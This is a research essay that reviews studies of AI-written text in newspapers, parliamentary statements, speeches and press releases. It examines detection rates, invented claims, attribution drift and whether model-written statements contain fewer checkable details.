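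A single writer can also change an outlet's output. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a business news site where one person writes more than 50 stories a day, apparently with heavy use of AI.

In a separate analysis of three national papers, Russell and colleagues found AI-written text more often in opinion than in news. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56 per cent of opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, 6.4 times the 0.71 per cent rate for their other articles. The ratio was ten at the Post but less than two at the Times. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI writing. Guest writers such as politicians and executives accounted for most of the use, and the papers' veteran columnists for almost none.

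A year later, Albergotti (2026) reported a similar count for Semafor in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*. Of 310 guest columns that the same three papers published over about a month, Pangram labelled 10 as AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16 per cent together. The earlier figure of 4.56 per cent included staff columnists, so comparing the two can't show how much use has grown.

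The column that prompted Semafor's count was direct. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write a Wall Street Journal piece attacking the Treasury Secretary's interventions in the bond market. Pangram scored it 100 per cent AI, and it contains a line that many readers would recognize as a model's ("This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management"). But it names its target and takes a side, and Druckenmiller signed it and publicly stood by it. The Journal's opinion editor defended it, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) adds that junior staff and public relations firms have long ghostwritten columns for famous people, so a model may be replacing a ghostwriter rather than the person who signs the column.

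An AI label is weak evidence of who did the thinking, as another author's account shows. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, told Semafor that his essay in the Post, which Pangram also scored 100 per cent AI, was based on his own thinking, and that he had then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. The Post requires guest writers to confirm that they did not use AI to create or alter their submissions.

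Model-written prose can also get into articles that journalists write themselves, through quotations. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on the longer quotations in 30,462 articles, and it flagged at least one quotation in 1,376 of them. Pangram had classified 973 of those articles as human-written overall. One flagged quotation, in the Calexico Chronicle, describes a grant for school grounds as "an important step forward in our efforts". Some of the flags are probably false, because Pangram is less reliable on short passages and official statements sounded like this long before 2022. If most are right, though, a newspaper could ban AI in its own newsroom and still print a good deal of AI-written text in the passages where officials say what they have done or will do.

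### Little disclosure, and more invented claims

Readers seldom learn that an article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure of AI use in only seven. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* reports that in an earlier round of 100 articles, the few disclosures appeared only in environmental reporting, such as weather forecasts and air-quality alerts.

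The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. The difference is too large to be chance, but the model may not be the only cause. Newspapers that rely on AI may have fewer staff to check facts, which would lead to more mistakes whoever wrote the first draft.

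Human-written articles probably still contain most of the errors because they are so much more common. If these rates held across the whole collection, AI-generated articles with a false claim would make up about 2.1 per cent of all articles (41 per cent of 5.2), and human-written articles with one would make up about 4.5 per cent (5 per cent of 90.9). These figures exclude mixed articles, which the researchers did not check.

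These errors are in one respect the opposite of vagueness. The Advocate-Messenger, a local paper, ran a flagged article about its own history that said it appears in print five days a week instead of two. Another flagged article, in the Santa Fe Reporter, said that a government programme would expire in June 2030 instead of 2027. Because both statements are specific, the researchers could show that they were wrong. A vaguer sentence, such as "the paper continues to serve its community in print", would have passed the check.

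### Model words in the news

Counting words can provide evidence about style without relying on an AI detector. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its endings with the journalists' own. "Emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's English endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with that meaning were among the words the model favoured in 24 of the 34 languages.

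Juzek then looked in published news for the 20 words in each language that the model overused most. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1 per cent more common on average and 25.5 per cent more common in English, while a comparison set of words fell by 4.5 per cent. The results ranged from a rise of 89 per cent in Romanian to a fall of 33 per cent in Persian. Juzek avoids strong claims about the cause because some of the words were already rising slowly before ChatGPT, and the mix of websites in the collection changed over the years in ways that could not be corrected for.

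English news has shifted less than scientific writing, and most of the words involved have little to do with commitment. But "emphasize" is worth watching because journalists use it to report speech. "The minister emphasized the importance of bridge repairs" names a speaker and a subject, but the reader doesn't learn what, if anything, the minister promised.

### More uniform, and less formal?

The spread of these words has not clearly made news more uniform. Axios reports a University of Southern California study in which the diversity of writing styles fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, in local news as well as in journals and social media. But Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, found more model-style words in English news from 2024 than in older articles, but no loss of variety. Of their three measures of vocabulary, one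 rose and two barely changed. The two studies could both be correct, because each article can use as wide a vocabulary as before while articles become more alike.

For *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Pennsylvania State University ran about 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 through three detectors, and counted an article as AI-written if at least two flagged it. The share of AI-written articles rose about tenfold in the opinion sections of local papers. Within AI-written opinion pieces, the first 40 per cent of the sentences looked most like AI writing and the last 20 per cent least, which suggests that writers often used a model for the opening and wrote the conclusion themselves.

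Their results on style rest on a much smaller sample, about 600 paragraphs from opinion pieces that GPTZero had classified most confidently. The AI paragraphs scored slightly lower for formality (0.75 against 0.77) and were slightly easier to read. They were also more uniform in one limited sense. Human writers at major papers had a richer vocabulary than those at local ones, and this gap almost disappeared in the AI paragraphs. Ansari and colleagues also report more adjectives and other modifiers, more function words (such as prepositions and articles), more nouns and punctuation, and fewer named people and groups:

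| Average per paragraph | Human | AI | AI ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns and punctuation | 96.6 | 119.3 | 1.24 |
| Function words | 74.3 | 91.2 | 1.23 |
| Adjectives, adverbs and numbers | 38.5 | 47.7 | 1.24 |
| Named people, nationalities and groups | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.81 |

The first three ratios are nearly identical, and the simplest explanation is that the AI paragraphs were about 24 per cent longer. If so, the increase in modifiers only reflects length, and the drop in names is larger than it looks, with about a third fewer names at equal length (0.81/1.24 ≈ 0.65). That would be a real loss of specificity, although the two sets of paragraphs had different authors and subjects, and some subjects call for more names.

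Russell and colleagues read old and new work by ten reporters who now use AI heavily, and they also thought that names and details had become scarcer. In 2019, one of the reporters described what a named water manager told a meeting on 30 April about restoring the Salton Sea in California. A flagged article by the same reporter describes a new state agency as "poised to lead the charge". But Russell and colleagues chose these excerpts as illustrations, and in another pair the flagged article is more specific. That article, about Guyana, gives the exact date of an American cease-fire plan, while the same reporter's human-written piece says only that the United Nations met on "Tuesday".

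*A Diachronic Comparable Corpus of Spanish Digital News (2017–2026)* (Sanjurjo-González, 2026) compares 801 articles that the Spanish newspaper 20minutos published between 2017 and 2021 with 801 from 2023 to 2026. Connecting words became more common ("también", or "also", rose by 21 per cent), and "contexto" ("context") gained more weight than any other word. Sanjurjo-González reads this as a move from reporting events towards framing them. Vocabulary variety did not change measurably.

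This is weak evidence about models. It covers one newspaper and uses the time period as a proxy for AI use instead of measuring it. Other things changed too, including the share of pandemic stories, which fell from 26 to 3 per cent, and the use of emoji, which almost vanished. Before the main analysis, software replaced every name and number with a label to keep subject matter from distorting the comparison. That was sensible for a study of style, but it removed the details a reader would use to check a story.

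### Models as average journalists

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, compared models with journalists on the same stories. Six models received the headline and first three words of New York Times articles from late 2023 and early 2024, and continued them. Software then analysed the grammar of every sentence. To measure variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

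H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all constructions that belong to type i. H is zero if a writer uses only one construction, and rises as the writer uses a wider range more evenly. The journalists scored 3.34 and the models between 3.22 and 3.28, a small difference.

The twelve Times journalists with enough text to compare differed more from one another than from the models, and the models differed very little from one another. Each model wrote like an average journalist. A reader might therefore notice nothing odd in one model-written article, but a newspaper full of them would lose most of the differences between its writers.

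The journalists also wrote more informally and directly, using expressions such as "haven't", "a couple dozen" and "at your own risk". This appears to contradict the Penn State result that AI text is less formal, but the difference in that study was tiny and came from opinion pieces, where human writers may be more formal than in the opening lines of a news story.

The models were also old, mostly small and not trained to follow instructions. This may explain why they used fewer participial clauses than the journalists, whereas Reinhart and colleagues found that post-trained models use far more than people do. A follow-up, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found that newer models with that training use less varied grammar and vocabulary than the old ones. It also compared Times articles from two different years and found that the human-written news had changed little.

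### Losing track of who said it

A model can make a story harder to check by separating a claim from the person who made it, even if it keeps every name and number. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools up to 300 news articles, court filings and other documents about the proposed American ban on TikTok, and asked them questions a reporter might ask. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40 per cent for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13 per cent for Google's NotebookLM, which cites its sources.

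In most of the errors, the tools described a document's purpose or audience without any basis, or presented an opinion as fact, rather than inventing names or figures. For example, a senator's view at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift". One researcher did all the coding, and the answers covered a single topic, so the study is better evidence that the error occurs than of how often it does.

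Suppose a senator tells a committee, "TikTok is a threat to national security." If a reporter attributes the claim to the senator, readers can easily check the transcript to confirm that the senator said it. Whether the claim is true is much harder to check, but readers know whose judgement it is and can ask what evidence the senator had and what the senator stood to gain. If a model drops "the senator said", the newspaper appears to be making the claim itself, and readers can check only whether it is true.

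The shortened sentence contains no hedge, so it would seem firm and direct if judged by counting hedges. The tools sometimes made the opposite change and wrote that something "is seen as" a threat, which sounds more careful but still doesn't tell the reader whose view it is. Attribution is easy to lose in editing because "the senator said" looks like padding, and an editor who asks a model for a tighter draft may not notice that it is gone.

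### A quotation in The New York Times

News articles can also attribute a model's words to a real person. On 14 April 2026 The New York Times published an article about the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, that quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the article attributed the words to a speech in March, and that the newspaper also printed them on page A7. On 1 May the newspaper replaced them with words Poilievre had actually used in a speech in April.

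The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, says the remark was "an A.I.-generated summary of his views" that the tool had "rendered as a quotation". It adds that the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, should have checked what the tool returned. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Times later emailed its freelancers a reminder of its rules on what they may submit.

The text may have been a fair summary of Poilievre's opinions, but the quotation marks falsely presented it as his exact words on a particular occasion. Readers could discover the error because the article gave the speaker, the month and the words. According to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a reader raised the problem with the reporter on Bluesky the day after publication. The correction came 16 days later.

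If the reporter had used the same summary without quotation marks, the article might have said that Poilievre "has been sharply critical of the defections". Few people would have questioned that, and the Times would probably have had nothing to correct, even though the sentence would have come from a model's unchecked summary of his views instead of from anything he said. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), which compiles Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes, can include only errors that somebody noticed, so such lists will tend to record false quotations and wrong dates and miss vague summaries that nobody could refute.

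## How much political, government and corporate text is model-written, and how does it read?

Governments and companies make their promises in speeches, official statements and press releases, and reporters take much of what they quote from these sources. Estimates of the model-written share of this text range from 2 to 27 per cent, partly because the researchers counted different things.

### Ministers' statements and members' motions

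Suvanto and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and Edinburgh Napier University ran their classifier on 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish parliamentary texts published since 2021. The table gives the percentage of texts flagged as a whole and the percentage with at least one flagged paragraph. The latest figures for both countries run to April 2026.

| British texts | Whole text | Any paragraph | Swedish texts | Whole text | Any paragraph |
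|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13 | 2.35 | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13 | 3.51 | 2021–22 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 2023 | 0.13 | 4.44 | 2022–23 | 0.11 | 1.66 |
| 2024 | 0.29 | 6.09 | 2023–24 | 1.85 | 4.06 |
| 2025 | 0.23 | 8.09 | 2024–25 | 4.73 | 7.99 |
| 2026 | 2.12 | 15.45 | 2025–26 | 6.47 | 9.43 |

Only the Swedish texts are motions, which are proposals that members put to their parliament, the Riksdag. The British texts are written statements from Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The paper often calls all of them "motions", and the title of Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) refers to "speeches and laws". Ministers use written statements to tell Parliament what the government has done or decided, and civil servants usually draft them, so the British figures are about government departments, not ordinary MPs. Chalmers University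 of Technology reports no significant difference between British and Swedish parliamentarians, but this compares British ministers with Swedish members.

The British figure of 15 per cent needs correcting for false positives, because the classifier also flagged 2.35 per cent of the statements from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If the false-positive rate was the same in 2026 and the classifier missed nothing, about 13 per cent of that year's statements contain a model-written paragraph. The same correction lowers the Swedish figure to about 8.5 per cent.

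Statements average about twelve paragraphs. If each of those British statements contained one model-written paragraph, models would have written only about 1 per cent of all the text. The real share could be much higher, because the classifier was trained on texts that models wrote from summaries, and it may not detect a civil servant's draft that a model only polished.

The share of whole British statements that the classifier flagged rose from 0.23 to 2.12 per cent, but the rates and the total number of texts imply that it flagged fewer than ten in 2026. The rise in flagged paragraphs is based on dozens of statements, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The Swedish figures are based on more texts, but they exclude motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which made up more than half of those submitted. Chalmers estimates that about 300 motions in the last session were AI-assisted, with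 no significant difference between the parties.

### Speeches

In September 2026 The Economist published an analysis of speeches in several legislatures, including Canada's, Britain's, Australia's, New Zealand's and the United States'. It ran the AI-text detector Pangram on contributions of more than 100 words, according to *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Pangram flagged as much as 20 per cent of what Canadian MPs said in late 2025, the second-highest rate of the countries compared. *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar share in Australia, about a tenth in the British House of Commons, and more than that in the House of Lords.

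Smith, a journalist in the Ottawa press gallery, at first thought the Canadian figure was too high. MPs already recite talking points from their leaders' offices, and backbenchers can get speeches on certain bills from civil servants. A detector might label such formulaic speeches as AI-written even if people wrote every word.

A smaller study of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, provides a check on this. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) paired each of 300 contributions from before ChatGPT's release with a later one of similar length on a similar kind of business. Pangram flagged none of the older ones. If it wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of such speeches, the chance of it flagging none of the 300 would be only about one in 20. Members of the Senedd also read out scripts before 2022, so formulaic speech alone doesn't seem to make Pangram flag a text, though Canadian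 debates may be more scripted than Welsh ones.

Of the 300 later contributions, Pangram flagged 43 as wholly or partly AI-generated. The rate was 1 per cent in the group from 2024–25, 15 per cent in early 2026 and 27 per cent after the 2026 election. Each group had only about 100 contributions, so the true rate after the election could easily be anywhere from 19 to 36 per cent. New members may account for some of the rise after the election. Allen did not choose the samples to represent all debate, and tested only speeches in English because Pangram doesn't cover Welsh. The flagged contributions came from all the major parties and included ministers' prepared replies.

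The Economist attributed a tenth of the words in the Commons to models, a far larger share than Suvanto and colleagues found in ministers' statements. This doesn't show that ministers' departments use models less than MPs do, because the two analyses used different detectors. Pangram, which The Economist used, may catch a good deal of text that Suvanto and colleagues' simpler classifier misses.

Allen quotes an MP from The Economist's article who denied using AI, although he and his assistant had "a bit of a running joke" that his style resembled it. His denial could be true, since people can pick up a model's habits from reading its prose.

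In July 2026, Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative, gave a speech in the New Brunswick legislature that clearly used chatbot text. He warned that citizens often expect more from advocacy offices than those offices have the power to do, then read out a chatbot's offer of "a more natural, flowing version of that section". Those words come from the chatbot's reply, although the headline of *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (Beschizza, 2026) calls them the prompt. The reply also contrasted the new version with "a series of short points", so the chatbot was apparently turning a list into a speech. Nothing in the reply shows who thought of the points. Oliver had plainly not read the text closely beforehand, but his warning was fairly definite and took a side.

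### Press releases and campaign websites

Liang and colleagues ran the largest study of text from companies and international organizations, applying their mixture method to 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from the United Nations. The method estimates the share of text that models wrote or substantially changed, not the number of releases that contain such text.

On Newswire, a service that distributes companies' announcements, the estimated share of model-written text reached 24.3 per cent in December 2023 and was 23.8 per cent in September 2024. On PR Newswire, which tends to serve larger companies, it was 16.4 per cent. The true shares may be a little lower, because the method attributed 2 to 3 per cent of corporate text written before ChatGPT existed to models. The share rose most steeply in releases about business, science and technology.

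The UN releases came from its country teams, the groups of UN agencies working in each country. The model-written share rose from 3.1 per cent in early 2023 to 10.1 per cent that summer and 13.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2024. It was about 20 per cent for teams in Latin America and the Caribbean. These figures don't cover statements from UN headquarters in New York, such as those of the Security Council.

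All of these estimates are more than two years old. They end before most of the growth that Allen and Suvanto and colleagues found in parliaments, so the current shares are probably higher.

Members of the public also use models when they write to institutions. Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or changed 17.7 per cent of the text in complaints to the American consumer finance regulator by August 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates than in areas with more (19.9 against 17.4 per cent). This somewhat supports the hope that models help people with less schooling put their case, but the researchers did not find out whether the complaints were more successful.

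There is less evidence on election campaigns. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes an October 2026 New York Times report that campaigns short of money have "rapidly adopted several AI tools", and that many of the candidates have not talked about it publicly. The Political Wire piece gives no figure to support its headline. A count would be useful because voters check these sites for candidates' promises.

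### What the texts say

None of these estimates measures what the flagged texts commit anyone to. Suvanto and colleagues review earlier research on models and political text, including work on the models' political leanings, their persuasiveness and the quality of the parliamentary speeches they generate, but mention no study of whether model-written political text is vaguer or contains less policy than other political text. Liang and colleagues speculate that models may suit companies that want to withhold sensitive information and "use more generic language". The direct evidence consists of a few examples and one linguistic comparison.

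In an early example from December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Conservative MP Luke Evans read a speech to the House of Commons. The Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked whether artificial intelligence had written it, and it had. The speech, in Hansard's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022), says that the country has proved "capable and resilient" and has stood by its values. The only detail a listener could check in the closing passage is a quotation attributed to Winston Churchill. Evans was giving a demonstration, so the speech may not be typical of what MPs get when they ask for help with a real debate. He also said that members might well have heard such a speech in the House anyway.

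Suvanto and colleagues print two passages that show the same resemblance. In the first, written by a model, the government promises that it "will continue to work with our partners" to uphold British values and interests, and that the United Kingdom will play "an active and constructive role" in some discussions. It is hard to think of evidence that would show this to be false. The second, from a real ministerial statement about an international meeting on whaling, says the UK achieved all its objectives and "worked tirelessly behind the scenes". That is not much easier to check, unless the minister had published the objectives in advance. The minister does at least name the meeting and acknowledge "fundamental differences in views" between the countries. The researchers chose both passages to show how their classifier works, so the passages don't show how often either kind of writing occurs.

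They also tried to disguise the model's passage by swapping in words that human writers of these statements prefer, changing "partners" to "allies", "uphold" to "protect" and "United Kingdom" to "UK". The classifier's score fell from 13.6 to 2.9, but it still labelled the text as model-written. None of the swaps made the promise more or less definite.

One cause of vagueness may be the material the models were given, rather than their style. The researchers had them work from summaries, on the assumption that politicians would typically start from a few key points. The English versions came out 29 to 41 per cent shorter than the originals. A model working from a summary can only omit or make up the dates and amounts that the summary left out. A minister's aide who gives even a good model three general points is likely to get a page of general prose.

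### Taking things for granted

*ChatGPT for President!* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) compares presuppositions in speeches by French and Italian politicians with those in speeches by ChatGPT-4. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting. "The council will continue to improve its bridges" presupposes that the council has been improving them. The negation, "The council will not continue to improve its bridges", presupposes the same thing, which is how linguists can tell that the past improvement is assumed, not claimed.

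Presuppositions help a speaker avoid scrutiny, because a listener who wants to object has to interrupt and dispute something that the speaker never quite said. Garassino and colleagues looked for those they call potentially manipulative, which slip in questionable content that serves the speaker. They concentrated on two kinds:

- **Definite descriptions.** Giorgia Meloni promised to demolish "the Euromonster", which takes it for granted that there is such a monster.
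- **Change-of-state verbs.** Emmanuel Macron spoke of starting to build a European power, which takes it for granted that nobody had started.

ChatGPT's speeches contained many potentially manipulative presuppositions. It used more change-of-state verbs than the politicians did, often in fixed phrases, while they used more definite descriptions. Its presuppositions were also more alike than theirs. An earlier study by the same researchers found that ChatGPT-3.5 used presuppositions less for criticism and more for stating positions. In that respect, the older model resembled politicians in office, who also tend to use them to state positions, according to other research that found opposition politicians use them to attack.

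The model-written line about continuing to work with partners fits this description. It has no hedges, and "will" makes it sound firm. But the promise is only to continue work that is presumed to be under way already, so a government could keep it without changing anything.

This doesn't establish that models make political speech more evasive. Meloni's promise to demolish the Euromonster is no easier to check than anything ChatGPT wrote. The comparison also covers only two languages and a model from 2024, and no politician delivered the model's speeches, so it can't show what members of the Senedd or the Canadian parliament say when they edit a newer model's output. Allen, who follows the Senedd, writes that it is "not immediately apparent" that its speeches have got worse as AI use has grown. That is one observer's impression, but Allen's method of pairing speeches would suit a proper test,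 which could compare the number of names, dates, amounts and promises in flagged and unflagged speeches on the same kind of business.

### What politicians say about it

Politicians who defend AI mostly talk about research and workload. The Canadian Conservative Sandra Cobena told The Canadian Press that AI is a great research tool if members use it with care. Her colleague Scott Reid used it during question period to find out which rule a heckler was breaking. The Labour MP Mike Reader says he needs AI to deal with his correspondence, and he told PoliticsHome that many MPs use tools like ChatGPT every day for letters and speeches.

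Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, a piece for the newsletter ThinkLabour, adds that Parliament faces a surge of public demand because models have made it much easier for constituents to write to an MP, which used to take time and some knowledge of government. Davey thinks it unreasonable to expect politicians to do without a tool that everyone else uses, including the news sites that criticize them for using it. The piece appeared in December 2026, a couple of weeks after Downing Street had to issue a statement because a special adviser had been photographed editing a speech with ChatGPT.

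Workload is a better reason to use a model for letters than for speeches, and several members distinguish between using AI to gather material and using it to write what they say. The Canadian Liberal Ben Carr sees nothing wrong with using AI to collect one's thoughts, but calls generating a whole speech "somewhat problematic". Greg Fergus, also a Liberal, doesn't think AI is useful in a place where members are supposed to discuss laws and represent people. The Conservative Luc Berthold chooses which of a model's sentences to use, which Oliver evidently did not do. He will take one if it is really good, but finds that AI usually can't express things the way he wants to.

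Others treat AI speeches as a joke. Reader and his team play "ChatGPT Bingo", listening for phrases such as "I rise to speak", which Tom Tugendhat complained about. Elin Jones, then the Senedd's presiding officer, told members in June 2025 that she had started a mental game of working out which speeches AI had generated. She thought she might have heard one in the previous two or three weeks.

Tugendhat also makes a more serious objection, in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* (2025). He asks whom members represent if they can't argue without a question from the whips, who manage party discipline, or "ChatGPT turning a handout into a speech". His complaint is as much about party handouts as about AI. Allen likewise points out that many members of the Senedd used to read out whatever a busy researcher gave them.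 In such cases the model has replaced another person's draft, so a fair comparison would be with that draft rather than with a speech the member wrote alone.

Whips and researchers normally know their party's policy. Suvanto and colleagues warn that when a model writes the text instead, its political leanings could introduce wording that contradicts that policy. A member who doesn't read the text carefully could then commit to something the party opposes, which is a separate problem from vagueness.

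Smith would solve both problems by banning prepared speeches, and cites a Canadian Speaker's ruling from 1956 that limited their use. A ban would make it harder for politicians to recite text written by a model or a civil servant. But it might not make speeches easier to check, because a minister speaking without notes is less likely to remember details such as a promise of 40 bridges by 31 March.

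## Do model-written statements contain less that can be checked?

To compare speeches written with and without a model, a researcher needs a way to count the details that a listener could check. Accounting researchers have one, which they developed in response to a similar complaint. Critics had long dismissed the sections of American annual reports that describe a company's risks as generic boilerplate, and regulators were asking companies to be specific. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, had software count the specific items in those sections and divide by the length:

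specificity = (people + organizations + places + dates + durations + percentages + sums of money) / (all words)

The score seems to measure something useful to readers, since Hope and colleagues found that analysts assessed a company's risk better when its disclosures were more specific.

### Scoring the bridge promise

The four versions of the council's promise score as follows, if each name, date or percentage counts as one item:

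| Statement | Items | Words | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Highways Department will repair 40 bridges by 31 March 2027. | 2 | 11 | 0.18 |
| There is an 80 per cent chance that the Highways Department will repair 40 bridges by 31 March 2027. | 3 | 19 | 0.16 |
| Significant progress is expected on bridge repairs. | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Repairs will be progressed. | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Unlike a count of hedges, the ratio separates the two promises residents can check from the two they can't. But it doesn't count the "40", because a number of bridges is not a date, a duration, a percentage or a sum of money. Deleting that number would raise the flat promise's score from 0.18 to 0.20, even though the department could then keep the promise by repairing only two bridges.

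A text can also contain many names but no commitment. "Councillor Jane Marsh of Northfield met the Highways Department in Leeds on 3 March 2026" has five items in 15 words and scores 0.33, nearly twice as much as the promise. A resident could check whether the meeting took place, but the sentence doesn't commit anyone to repairing anything.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studies what companies' annual reports disclose about AI, classes a statement as boilerplate if it would fit equally well in any other company's report. "Repairs will be progressed" would count as boilerplate, because any council could publish it in any year. The test depends on what a sentence conveys rather than how many names it contains, so it could detect the loss of the "40". But someone has to judge each statement, and with thousands of texts researchers usually leave that to a language model.

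### When models do the counting

Models are unreliable at measuring specificity even when the rule is explicit. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Boustanifar and Mansouri gave seven models the transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which a company's managers answer analysts' questions. They asked each model to score the answers on 13 measures, including the specificity ratio.

They then checked whether the models ranked the calls in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means that two models rank the calls identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The average for pairs of models was 0.85 for how positive the managers sounded. For the specificity ratio it was only 0.23, the lowest of all 13 measures, even though that ratio depends on counting and positivity is a matter of judgement.

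The models miscounted both the specific items and the total words. Their median number of specific items per call ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. Conventional software gives an average ratio of 0.013, which implies roughly 50 items in answers of about 3,900 words. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice it. According to its output, DeepSeek's model estimated the word count by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When Boustanifar and Mansouri used the true word counts instead, the average correlation rose to 0.47.

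Newer models agree with each other more. On a sample of 250 calls, the scores from two models from September 2026 had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for their predecessors. That still leaves a lot of room for disagreement, so a finding that AI-written speeches are less specific could depend on which model scored them. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using ordinary software to count the words.

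### What happens to details in a rewrite

Model-written text may not contain fewer details than human text, although many people assume it does. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports a "specificity score" that was slightly higher for AI text than for human text in all three collections it compared. This is only weak evidence, because scores with that name don't all count the same things. *READER* (2026) includes "few concrete names/numbers/places" in the list of signs of machine writing it gives its AI detector, but this is an instruction rather than a measured result.

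Comparisons of this kind don't account for how much detail the model was given. A model that rewrites a detailed draft only has to keep the details, while one that writes from a prompt with few facts has little to keep.

In the experiment on detectors described earlier, Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts and counted how many of each abstract's numerals reappeared. Every version kept all the numerals in at least half of its rewrites.

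This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 32 per cent of the original abstracts contained no numerals and automatically received a perfect score. If 50 out of 100 rewrites kept everything, and 32 of those had nothing to lose, then only 18 of the other 68 kept every numeral. So the result guarantees this for only about a quarter of the abstracts that had numerals. The average share of numerals kept is more informative, after a correction for the automatic scores:

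average where numerals existed = (reported average − 0.323) / 0.677

The reported averages ran from 0.748 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.904 for Muse-Glimmer, or about 63 and 86 per cent after correction. For capitalized terms, a rough stand-in for names, the corrected range is 66 to 85 per cent. Some of the numerals counted as lost had only changed form, as when "0.37" became "37%". But the measure cannot show whether a number still describes the same thing, or whether the model added new ones.

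Lack of space was not the main problem, as 64 per cent of the rewrites were longer than the originals. The procedure probably caused some of the loss, since the models wrote from bullet points and could not include any number missing from them. The prompt also asked for an abstract that would explain the work to a general reader, which is a reason to leave out technical figures. Asking a model to polish a press release would probably cause less loss.

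Two people also compared 80 of the rewrites with the originals. Both noticed missing details, and one noticed invented ones too, including a laboratory procedure that the original never mentioned. Another rewrite changed a finding about Eurasians to one about "Europeans and East Asians", which is more specific but makes a different claim.

Commercial rewriting tools have similar faults. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested 11 "humanizers", which reword AI text so that detectors will take it for human writing. Ten of them altered at least one number or name in a fifth or more of the documents. But one openly available model kept at least 97 per cent of the numbers and names in fact-dense American federal texts, so rewriting can preserve most details. Even at 97 per cent, a press release with 30 names and numbers would lose about one on average. An official could find the missing one by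 using software to list the names and numbers in both versions.

### Writing from a thin prompt

The most extreme shortage of names comes from an experiment in which the model was given no real events to report. *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (Babalola, Ojokoh and Boyinbode, 2025) compares 510 bad-news headlines written by Llama 3 with 66 real headlines. After common words such as "the" were removed, proper nouns made up 0.5 per cent of the remaining words in the model's headlines and 15.4 per cent in the real ones. Numerals made up 2.9 per cent of the remaining words in the real headlines and were absent from the model's.

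The prompt explains much of this gap. The researchers asked for "general negativity" that was not specific to any group, and the sample headline in their checklist, "Train hits transport bus, scores injured", doesn't name a place either. Real headlines contain names because they report events that happened to particular people. Llama 3 could have included names only by making up events, so leaving them out was more honest in this case.

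The same problem arises when a press officer prompts a model to "write a statement saying that the bridge repairs are going ahead". The prompt doesn't include how many bridges the council will repair, or by when. The model can produce "significant progress is expected", which scores zero for specificity, or invent the details and produce "the Highways Department will repair 35 bridges by 30 June 2027", which scores as well as the genuine promise. The invented claims in AI-written newspaper articles show that models sometimes do make up missing details. A high specificity score is therefore a good sign only if the details are true, which the ratio doesn't measure.

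A model that can look up facts has less need to omit or invent them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested this on Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another used the results to write a note, or wrote nothing if the evidence was too thin. The system published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and the study compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

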